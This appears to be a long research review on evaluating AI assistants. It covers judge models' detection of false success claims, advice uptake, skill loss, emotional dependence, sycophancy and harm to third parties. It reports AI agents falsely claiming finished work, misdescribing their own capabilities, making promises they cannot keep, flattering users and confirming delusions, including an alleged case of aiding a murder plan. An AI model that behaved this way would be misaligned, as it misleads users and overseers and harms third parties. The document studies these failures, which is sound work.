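Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that an agent had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. For 56 of them, even the full records didn't establish what state the work had been in. The agent's admission doesn't settle the question, since a model may concede simply because the user pushed back.

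### Why judge models disagree about finished work

Judge models often miss false claims that the log could expose. Advani tested how well five of them separated false successes from real ones in the customer service transcripts. The best judge had an AUROC of 0.64, meaning it had a 64% chance of rating a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5. If reviewers could read only the 10% of conversations ranked most suspicious, they would find 13% of the false successes using that judge's ranking and 72% using a simple classifier based on word counts.

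The judges seem to have taken confident language as evidence of success. Removing the closing message or giving them the full task specification didn't help much, so their errors probably came largely from misreading the evidence.

Yang and colleagues got far better results with a newer model. Their detector, built on GPT-6 Astra, splits a report into separate claims and checks each against the records, using a list of common types of false claims. It achieved a macro-F1 of 0.93, about 13 points higher than the same model did when simply asked whether the report contained unfaithful claims.

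The two studies used different kinds of labels. Advani's labels depended partly on the final state of a database. Yang and colleagues' labels came from people who read the same records as the detector, so the 0.93 measures agreement about what those records support and does not show that judge models can now verify finished work. If a payment system confirmed a refund and then lost it, the detector and the human annotators could agree perfectly and both be wrong, and someone would have to check the account to find the error.

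### Promises to remember or check back

When the assistant says it will ask about the cough on Friday, nobody can yet know whether it will. To do so, it must use a software feature that lets it start a conversation or send a notification. If the product has no such feature, the assistant has made a promise it cannot keep.

A transcript often doesn't show whether the assistant can keep a promise it makes. In *Tailored to you*, a personalisation trial from Google DeepMind (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), people talked to a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version kept nothing between sessions, while another received a written summary of the earlier conversations. If each version had told a participant on the first day that it would remember her quarrel with her sister, the two transcripts could have been identical. Only the version that received summaries could have kept the promise,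 and only if the summary mentioned the quarrel.

Products also differ in whether the assistant can message the user first. The companion in the *RealCompanion* logs often did, so a promise to check back would have been plausible there. The same promise would be false from an assistant that can only reply. An evaluator therefore has to know the product as well as the model.

Counts of user complaints give a rough idea of how often assistants misdescribe their own abilities. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted failures that users had reported. The agent gave a false account of what it had done in 10.3% of them, and misdescribed its tools or capabilities, such as whether it could send an email, in 3.1%. Promises to remember or check back may be only a small part of that 3.1%. Complaints probably undercount these promises, because a user who has forgotten that the assistant promised to write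 on Friday won't notice when it doesn't.

An empty promise can be worse than no promise. The woman might have put a reminder in her own calendar if the assistant hadn't offered to remember for her. A grader with a list of the product's features can mark such promises down. If the product does have the feature, the grader can check the log for a saved note or a scheduled message. Only a later conversation will show whether the assistant used the note sensibly.

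### How many people follow the advice

Users' actions are harder to trace because most leave no record that a developer can see. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked users about their actions in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, recruited a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Each had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

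The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine versions of the chatbot. Participants using eight of the versions discussed a personal matter they had chosen from health, careers or relationships. The comparison group used the ninth and discussed hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned to report whether they had followed the advice and to repeat a set of well-being questionnaires.

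Of the participants who had discussed a personal matter, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. When judge models rated the stakes of the advice as high, more than 60% still reported following it.

The personal advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over talking about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal matter felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice reported feeling better than those who hadn't, but this was equally true for advice about hobbies. Perhaps following almost any suggestion helps a little. Or people who were ready to make a change may have both acted on the advice and felt better for other reasons.

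The trial has three important limits. Participants reported their own behaviour and may have wanted to please with their answers. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the comparison can't show whether personal advice is better than no conversation. And three weeks is a short time for the benefits of career advice to appear.

Some of the 75.6% may have planned to do the same thing anyway, so the figure also doesn't measure how many users acted because of the assistant. Subtracting the hobby group's 59.5% doesn't correct for this, because that group received different advice.

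The transcripts gave few clues about who would act on the advice. Participants who followed it received messages of similar length to those who didn't, and the number of turns, questions and objections from the participant showed no clear link with following it. Participants were somewhat more likely to follow the advice when the conversation contained more pieces of it. Those who said right after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to say later that they had. Asking a single question about intentions at the end of a conversation can therefore add useful evidence, though it doesn't replace the follow-up.

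### Intentions over five days

In a study by Akbulut and colleagues, 992 participants talked with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. After each day's conversation, they rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with the statement "I would act on the advice that the AI chatbot gave me today." The researchers call this advice uptake, but it measures intention, and they did not check whether participants acted on the advice.

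Besides the versions without memory and with summaries, a third chatbot received a profile based on a long questionnaire that the participant had filled in beforehand. After the first session, stated uptake was lower with both personalised versions than with the version without memory, by 0.34 points for the one with summaries and 0.39 for the one with the profile. It then rose over the sessions in all three groups, most steeply in the profile group, which made up about 0.2 points of its initial gap over the five days.

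One explanation the researchers offer is that people dislike a chatbot that seems to know them before they have got used to it. That could be true of the profile version, but it fits the memory version less well, because on the first day there was nothing to remember. Akbulut and colleagues note that both personalised versions had instructions on how to personalise, which the plain one lacked, and the wording of those instructions may have produced the early gap.

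Luettgau and colleagues found a small effect in the opposite direction: 77.7% of participants reported following advice from a chatbot that had their personal details, compared with 73.6% for one that didn't. The two results are compatible, because the other study asked about intentions on the day, while this one asked about actions weeks later and covered a wider range of subjects. But a developer who used only one of these measures might have concluded that personalisation makes people less likely to follow advice, or more likely, depending on the measure.

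### Why more uptake is not always better

A higher rate of following does not by itself show that an assistant is better, because people also follow bad advice. Suppose two assistants each give 100 pieces of advice, 80 of them good for the person who receives them and 20 bad.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice that users follow | 60 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Bad advice that users follow | 15 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
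| Overall uptake | 75% | 65% |

Assistant B has lower uptake, but its users are better off. They get the same benefit from the good advice and avoid most of the bad advice, perhaps because B explains its reasons well enough for them to spot mistakes. B is at least as good in both rows, so this conclusion doesn't require weighing benefits against harms.

In the UK trial, a filter blocked replies that a model had flagged as harmful, so participants never saw them. The researchers' manual check suggested that 22 of the 2,302 participants would otherwise have received at least one potentially harmful reply. Without such a filter, users who followed advice as readily would be less protected.

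Uptake is also a risky target for training. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to report following a chatbot's advice when it had flattered them more. This was only a correlation, but a developer who rewarded uptake might end up with a more flattering assistant whose advice was no better. Similarly, Donabedian wrote that researchers could judge a doctor's manner by whether patients comply, but that compliance itself has to be validated by its effect on health.

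A better measure separates good suggestions from bad ones. After the last session, Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to list uses for a paperclip, with help from an AI that offered both possible and impossible ideas. Participants who had used the memory version accepted about 0.5 more possible ideas, on average, than those who had used the plain version. The two groups did not clearly differ in how many impossible ideas they accepted. This is a tentative result from an exploratory analysis, but the task shows how to observe what people accept instead of asking them. With real advice, someone first has to decide which suggestions were good for the user.

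Turning down good advice can also be a sound choice. A user may know something the assistant doesn't, be unable to afford what it suggests, or care more about something else. If users follow more of the advice over several days, they may have found good reason to trust it, or they may have begun to depend on it. If the woman with the cough never saw her doctor, someone following up who asked only whether she had gone would record a failure. If they asked why she hadn't, they might learn that a pharmacist had looked at the tablet the next morning and rung the doctor for her.

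## User reliance, skill and emotional dependence

A user who accepts nearly everything an assistant suggests may have learned that it is usually right, or may have stopped checking. An evaluator can't tell which just from knowing that the user acted on a piece of advice, and also needs to know how the user responds when the advice is wrong.

### Accepting and rejecting advice

Researchers often sort decisions by whether the assistant was right and whether the user accepted its answer.

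| | The user accepts | The user rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| The assistant is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) uses "overreliance" for human decisions that follow a model's mistakes. This label can be unfair to the user. Someone who would have made the same mistake alone is no worse off for accepting it from an assistant. And if an assistant is right 99 times in 100, following it may be the best policy even though the user will be wrong the other time. In a stricter sense, overreliance means relying on the assistant when one's own judgement or another source would have served better. This is easier to judge over many decisions than over one.

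In an invented example, two bookkeepers each use an assistant to mark 100 expenses as deductible or not. The assistant is right about 80 of each bookkeeper's expenses, and each bookkeeper accepts 80 of its suggestions.

| | Bookkeeper A | Bookkeeper B |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 76 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| All suggestions accepted | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
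| Expenses marked correctly | 92 | 68 |

There are only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong suggestion produces the right one. A therefore marks 76 + 16 = 92 expenses correctly, more than the 80 the assistant gets right alone. B accepts four suggestions in five whether they are right or wrong, and so marks 64 + 4 = 68 correctly, fewer than the 80 B would have got by accepting every suggestion.

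Let p be the share of suggestions that are right, r the share of right suggestions that the user accepts, and w the share of wrong ones. Then

acceptance rate = p × r + (1 − p) × w

final accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w).

A developer whose product logs only how often users accept suggestions has the first figure but not the second. Real users can be closer to B than to A. In the UK trial of medical advice by Bean and colleagues, participants picked out the models' correct suggestions only slightly more often than chance.

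### Why a transcript rarely fills the table

A grader would have to know whether the tablet caused her cough and whether she believed the assistant to place the woman in the table. She may have already suspected the tablet and wanted a second opinion. She may have read the leaflet in the box that evening and trusted that instead.

Some transcripts contain more evidence of how a user relies on the assistant. A user who writes "I make it 40, is that right?" has given their own answer before seeing the assistant's, and a coding tool may log which of its edits the programmer kept. But a programmer who keeps an edit may have tested it thoroughly in another window or not looked at it at all.

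Researchers can fill in the table by asking people to decide before they see the advice and again afterwards. If someone answers correctly, then sees wrong advice and switches to a wrong answer, the advice has done harm. The cases have to include enough wrong advice, so researchers may need to plant some. But having to commit to an answer first may make people think harder than they normally would.

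Another method is to give advice on a random selection of cases and withhold it on the rest. People can then work as usual, but the researcher learns only the average effect of the advice. That average would matter for bookkeeper B. If B marks 60 expenses in 100 correctly without the assistant, the assistant has helped even though B accepts its advice carelessly, but if B normally gets 85 right, B gets 17 fewer right with the assistant.

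### Three kinds of dependence

People who worry that users depend on AI may be thinking of quite different things, and each calls for its own measurement.

| Kind of dependence | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on a task | A bookkeeper accepts the assistant's marking of an expense | Decisions with and without advice |
| Loss of a skill, or failure to form one | The bookkeeper can't mark expenses alone | Later tests without the assistant |
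| Emotional dependence | A user feels unable to get through a bad evening without the assistant | The same validated questionnaire, given several times |

A validated questionnaire is one that researchers have tested to see whether its questions measure what they are meant to measure.

Reliance, loss of skill and emotional dependence can occur separately. Someone who kept books by hand for twenty years may give the work to software and lose little skill. A trainee may be unable to do the work without an assistant yet feel no attachment to it, and a lonely person may grow attached to a chatbot without ever asking it for information.

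Records of use are plentiful, but they mostly concern the first kind. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that usage data cover huge numbers of people but don't show whether anyone is learning, while controlled experiments can measure learning only on a smaller scale.

### Learning to program with an assistant

Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work and differ in the skill they have acquired. Shen and Tamkin looked for such a difference in a randomised experiment. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half of the developers could consult a GPT-4o assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz about the library without AI.

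The developers who had used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The quiz gap was widest on debugging questions. Developers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them unaided, and Shen and Tamkin think this is why they learned more.

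A grader who saw only the finished code would have preferred the AI group. Everyone in that group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time on the second.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How the developer used the assistant | Developers | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
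| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

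Transcripts do contain clues about learning, because they show whether a user asks for explanations. But these groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own ways of working. Those who asked good questions might have learned more with any tool, so the table doesn't show that asking for explanations would help the others learn.

The experiment took about an hour and measured understanding straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap would last. The developers also had little reason to learn, because they were told to finish as fast as possible and each received a flat $150. Current coding agents do far more of the work than a chat window does. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss of learning to be larger with such agents, but they didn't test one.

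### Students who learned more with AI

An experiment at Middlebury College had the opposite result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. They let a randomly chosen group use AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, that group scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the other students, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, the group was still 5.1 points ahead.

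That is a gain of 0.27 standard deviations (SD) on the first test. The standard deviation measures how widely students' scores are spread, which lets researchers compare results from different tests. The test had only five multiple-choice questions, and the average gain was about a third of a question.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their opposite results. Contractor and Reyes told students that their pay depended on their performance, which gave them a reason to learn. The work AI took over was also different. Students who could use it spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching for information, and the test covered the facts and concepts they had been reading about. For the developers, AI took over writing and fixing code, which was the practice they needed.

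The Middlebury students whose chat logs showed them using ChatGPT mainly for explanations kept their test gains a week later, and the essays they later wrote without AI tended to be better. Students who had it draft their text wrote better essays on the day, but that improvement had disappeared a week later. Like the developers, the students chose how to use the tool, so the comparison can't establish that their choice caused the different results.

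### Colonoscopies without the software

Experienced people may also lose skills they already have. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this in only one study (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). It concerned colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland introduced software that helps doctors spot adenomas, but doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

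Budzyń and colleagues compared those unassisted procedures from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If the software caused the fall, about 6 in every 100 unassisted patients had an adenoma that the same doctors would have caught a few months earlier.

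Using the software may not have caused the fall in how often doctors found adenomas without it, because nobody assigned the patients or the periods at random. If doctors tended to use the software for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer to find. The season or some other change at the centres could also have contributed. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded.

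Even a perfect recording of one procedure wouldn't show whether a doctor's skill had declined. A doctor who finds nothing may have missed an adenoma, or the patient may not have had one. The researchers could see the decline only by looking across hundreds of patients, at procedures in which the software was switched off.

### AI tutors in university courses

The evidence from university courses is mixed too. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, October 2026) reports a trial with 2,379 students at the University of Maryland. The researchers randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add an AI assistant to their courses for one term (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on material the instructor had selected.

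In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. The estimate across all the courses was a drop of 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker statistical support. Students with access also participated much less in online course activities such as discussions and quizzes.

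It is tempting to conclude that students leaned on the tutor and stopped learning. But only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those did so in a single session. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that a tool so few people used could hardly have had such a large effect. The arithmetic supports him. If the whole 0.29 SD loss came from the 15% who used the tutor, their grades would have to fall by

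0.29 / 0.15 ≈ 1.9 SD

on average, which would take a typical student to roughly the bottom 3% of the class. That isn't believable for a tool that many of them opened once.

Perhaps the instructors taught differently once they had the assistant, or the two groups of 15 instructors happened to grade differently. The trial provides no evidence that offering this tutor helped, and only weak evidence that using it damaged anyone's skills. A final grade can also include coursework, so it doesn't measure only what a student can do alone.

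In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) measured skill better, using exams that ruled out AI, typically on paper and under supervision. They encouraged instructors to design their own AI tools, which ranged from tutors that ask questions to role-play with simulated business partners, and randomly chose which classes would start immediately and which would wait a term. The trial covered 7,200 students, mostly in applied science and mathematics courses. Compared with earlier years, exam scores rose by 0.32 SD more in the classes with AI than in those still waiting (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59).

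Li and colleagues think their trial succeeded because instructors knew what their students needed. Most of the tools required students to attempt a problem before they received the answer. The Maryland instructors could have switched their assistant to a mode that guides students towards an answer, but only two had it in that mode at the end of term. The contrast fits the idea that design matters but doesn't prove it, because the trials differed in many other ways and Li and colleagues had too few classes to tell which designs worked.

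They also found no detectable change in attendance, other records of engagement, or students' course ratings. A university that had checked only those measures would have missed the gain in learning.

### Four weeks of daily conversation

Emotional dependence is harder to test for because it has no equivalent of an exam. Researchers mostly ask people how they feel, and they need to ask more than once. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) contrast a user who mentions depressive thoughts in one conversation with a user whose conversations show a trend over time. They also list existing questionnaires on compulsive chatbot use, unhealthy attachment and behavioural dependency.

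MIT and OpenAI ran one of the largest trials of this kind, and Fang and colleagues published its main results in 2025. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked, and to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice. They measured loneliness and how much participants socialised with other people.

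Heavier use was associated with worse outcomes, but growing loneliness might have led some people to talk to ChatGPT for longer. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how the same people would have felt after a month without it.

The final analysis covered 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Some of the others withdrew or skipped surveys, and the researchers excluded many for missing daily tasks or sending too few messages. The results therefore provide little evidence about people who tried the chatbot and lost interest, who are presumably the least likely to become dependent on it.

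In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Participants completed a 20-item loneliness questionnaire four times. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or in the quality of their social lives. A trial of this size could easily miss a small effect, or a large effect on a few people.

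The repeated questionnaires did show one difference. On days 7 and 14, the chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game group, but there was no clear gap on days 1 and 21. Researchers would have missed this difference if they had measured only at the beginning and end, and might have announced a worrying effect if they had stopped after a week.

### Choosing AI or a person for personal talk

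In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) examine whether a month of daily conversation with AI changed whom participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial would choose to talk to about personal matters. The earlier findings come from the same 981 people, so this paper does not provide independent support for them. Participants answered separately about AI and about people, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.

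| Daily topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a person, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, then 43.2% | 82.6%, then 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9%, then 34.4% | 80.5%, then 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2%, then 19.0% | 83.1%, then 81.6% |

Talking about personal matters seems to have made people more willing to do so again with an AI. This result calls for caution because the personal group was already 11 points more likely to choose AI than the non-personal group before the trial began. Random assignment seldom produces such a large gap in groups of this size, so different kinds of people may have dropped out of each. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the starting preference, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

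A shift in preference isn't the same as dependence. Someone who finds ChatGPT good for talking through a quarrel has learned something useful, and most of the personal group would still choose a person. The participants also only reported what they would do, and nobody tracked whom they actually turned to.

Judge models counted 13 kinds of behaviour in each person's messages and the chatbot's replies over the month, and 12 were associated with the person's later preferences. The odds of choosing AI afterwards were about twice as high when the share of messages in which the chatbot validated the person's feelings was one standard deviation higher. But people who already leaned towards AI may have talked to it more about their feelings, which would have given it more to validate.

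Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments that show how little the words alone reveal about a person's experience. Participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional event with an AI or a stranger, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Among participants assigned to the AI, those who had wanted an AI rated it as more empathetic than those who had wanted a human did. Yet a judge model found no difference in the empathy of the AI's messages to the two groups.

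Some researchers hope to avoid questionnaires by having a model estimate people's scores from their writing. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a starting point. But they warn that such estimates are weak approximations tied to a particular context unless researchers validate them properly. Validating them means giving people the questionnaires as well.

### When delegation is harmless

Someone might object that this treats ordinary delegation as harmful. Many people who use a calculator would struggle with long division on paper, but hardly anyone thinks the calculator has harmed them. Shen and Tamkin themselves note that accounting software freed professionals from calculation so they could look for better tax strategies. On this view, a lower score on an unaided test may only mean that people have stopped practising a skill they no longer need.

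The objection is right about many tasks. Suppose delegating saves time s on each job. On a share q of jobs, the tool is missing or makes an error, and each of these jobs costs an extra L because the user no longer has the skill to cope. Delegation saves time overall as long as

s > q × L.

If delegating saves ten minutes a job and each failure adds two hours, it saves time overall when fewer than one job in 12 goes wrong. Calculators easily meet this standard because they are almost always at hand and almost never wrong. AI assistants fail more often, but they are improving, and each improvement strengthens the case for delegating.

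Relying on AI can also lead to errors, and the person they harm may not be the one who saved time. A doctor may work comfortably with detection software for years, while the person harmed is a patient whose adenoma is missed on a day when the software is out of service. Programmers who have to approve AI-written code also need to be able to find its mistakes, and the developers with the assistant lagged furthest behind in debugging.

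One sign of harmful reliance is that people do worse when the tool errs than they would have with no tool. A researcher can test this by planting errors, as with the bookkeepers. Another sign is that people who have used the tool do worse without it than similar people who never used it, on tasks they will realistically have to do alone. The colonoscopy study looked for this kind of harm. Someone who can't do long division but always has a reliable calculator shows neither sign.

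Emotional dependence needs a different standard, because talking to a chatbot every night isn't a task with a right answer. A retired man who enjoys the conversation and sees his friends as often as before may have no problem. Another who keeps meaning to stop and can't, or who wishes he were ringing his sister instead, has a dependence he doesn't endorse. Both men could have the same conversation with the chatbot on a given night, so somebody would have to ask them to tell the two cases apart.

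Users' answers about their reliance on an assistant might be wrong, since people can overestimate how much a tool helps them and misjudge how much they depend on it. An evaluator could ask volunteers to go without the assistant for a week, then find out whether they managed it and how they felt. This test could harm someone who relies on the assistant to get through a crisis, so the evaluator would first have to arrange other support.

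## Harm that appears after the conversation or to other people

An assistant's advice can harm someone else even when the user is happy with the assistant and relies on it no more than they want to. Suppose a tenant asks for a letter accusing his landlord of keeping his deposit unfairly. The assistant writes a firm, clear letter, and the tenant is delighted. He didn't mention that he had burned the carpet, so a grader would find nothing wrong with the transcript, but the landlord spends the next month answering a false accusation.

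Downstream harm is harm that a conversation contributed to and that happens after it or to someone outside it. The examples in this table are invented.

| Who suffers | Harm from one act | Harm from many small shifts |
|---|---|---|
| The user | A man takes a dangerous dose that the assistant suggested | A woman grows a little surer each week that strangers are following her |
| A third party whom the user describes | A landlord receives a false accusation | A husband finds his wife less patient with him after months of chatbot sympathy |
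| The public | A bakery prints a label that leaves out an allergen | Many people drift towards an opinion that the assistant slightly favours |

A grader can often find the reply that led to a single harmful act, but when harm comes from many small shifts, there may be no such reply. Suppose a woman's certainty that strangers are following her rises by 0.1 points per conversation, on a scale from 0 to 10, and a grader flags any conversation that raises it by a full point. After 40 conversations she is 4 points more certain, and the grader has flagged none of them. A stricter threshold wouldn't help much, because a person's certainty can easily vary by 0.1 points from one day to the next.

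### People who appear only in the user's account

Harm to third parties is the hardest to judge from a transcript. If a tenant asks an assistant about a problem with their landlord, the tenant can correct the assistant's misunderstandings, but the landlord doesn't know that the conversation took place. Both the assistant and the grader have only the tenant's version of events.

Ordinary requests can affect people other than the user. *TrustMI* (2026), a study of how assistants trust their users, lists several, such as a request for a complaint based on what a supplier supposedly promised, or for a script for confronting someone that night. Most people who ask for such help are presumably honest, and an assistant that demanded proof from all of them would be of little use.

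Following up with the user can miss harm to other people. The tenant would probably report that the letter worked, because he got his deposit back. An evaluator would have to ask the landlord, who never agreed to take part in a study, and contacting her could reveal the tenant's private conversation.

There is little research on people in this position. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were designed for one user but came to involve other people. It records 123 instances of such involvement. In 100 of these, the other people used the assistant themselves or dealt directly with it or its messages. Only 8 concerned people who just appeared in a user's messages, files or other information.

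A transcript can show some one-sidedness. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), a study of young adults in the US, notes that a chatbot typically gets only one side of a conflict and can reinforce it. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes a test for this, in which a model takes posts from people asking whether they behaved badly and rewrites them in the third person, keeping every material fact. If an assistant excuses "I" but blames "Person A" for the same act, it is favouring whoever tells the story. The test can't reveal whether the story is true, because the rewritten version repeats any false claims.

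Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a current lawsuit over a much graver version of the problem. The suit alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's false belief that her husband was abusive and then helped her plan to murder him. Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* reports that OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with police. If the allegations are true, a grader could have recognised the murder plan immediately, but not the earlier falsehoods about the husband.

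### Signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched for early signs of harm in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

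One example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure them into putting economic needs first. It might also draft them a public comment that misstates their position.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured each conversation's potential to disempower the user. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales. For conversations rated moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that disempowerment had occurred.

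| What may be distorted | Example of a severe case | Share of conversations rated severe | Share with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user leaves moral judgements to the assistant | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

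Each severe form therefore occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk also varied by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

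Many of these conversations were about third parties. When the assistant risked distorting a user's beliefs, the most common subject was what someone else thought or felt. When users asked the assistant to make moral judgements for them, they most often wanted it to judge a person in their lives, and it called some partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". But the researchers measured the effect on users, and left the study of harm that users do to others through AI for future work.

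The signs of actual harm came from what users wrote later in the same conversation. In about 720 conversations (0.048%), users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Some reported ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief. In about 270 (0.018%), users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages the assistant drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

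Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a likely lower bound, because someone who regrets a message may never return to the conversation to say so. That reasoning is sound for regret, but the figures for false beliefs could be too high or too low. The judge model couldn't check whether anyone was really following the user, and a woman whose former partner is stalking her might write much the same messages as a woman with a delusion. The researchers also couldn't confirm that users did what they described, or look at a user's other conversations.

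The severity ratings are rough too. More than 95% of the judge model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The researchers warn against reading their rates as precise estimates.

User ratings can't replace this kind of search. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher thumbs-up rate than average, as did those in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. The rate was well below average for conversations with signs that users had acted or judged against their own values, probably because many of those users had come to regret it. Users therefore seem to mark a conversation down only for harm they recognise, and may even rate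 it more highly when they miss the harm. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated more careful replies.

### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

An experiment can show more about how flattery affects people later. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, May 2026) randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to one of four conditions: a sycophantic chatbot that actively affirmed their views, a neutral chatbot, a chatbot that challenged them, or no chatbot. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o.

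Participants who used a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, each at least seven turns long. They chose from 16 personal topics, many involving a questionable decision such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. The chatbot kept no memory between sessions. The analysis covered 1,364 people.

| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral chatbot | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
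|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with social interactions, on a 7-point scale | 5.51 compared with 5.70 | 0.20 |
| Preference for asking close friends and family for advice over the chatbot | 0.37 points smaller | 0.19 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference | 0.08 |
| Time spent with other people | No clear difference | 0.03 |
| Intellectual humility | No clear difference | 0.01 |

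Cohen's d is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, and the table leaves out its sign. An effect of 0.20 is small. If someone picked one person at random from each group, the person with the sycophantic chatbot would be the less satisfied of the two about 56% of the time, where no effect would give 50%. (This assumes that satisfaction follows a bell curve in both groups.)

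The finding on satisfaction is also tentative. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and three of the trial's four main outcomes showed no clear effect. The comparison was with a neutral chatbot, so it doesn't show that people became less satisfied than they would have been with no chatbot. The trial used topics where uncritical agreement was likely to matter, and three weeks is too short to tell whether the effect would grow or fade.

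A grader reading one session could easily have spotted the flattery, but participants' reports after each session would have suggested that it was doing them good. They felt better and more understood after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the neutral one, and found the conversations more helpful. The lower satisfaction appeared only when researchers asked about other people and compared hundreds of participants. A difference of 0.19 points on a 7-point scale is too small to notice in one person, and the participants may not have been aware of it.

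The researchers attribute the lower satisfaction to the chatbot raising participants' standards. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the humans in their lives than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and people with a smaller gap tended to be less satisfied with their social lives. This explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't vary the gap independently, so something else may have lowered satisfaction.

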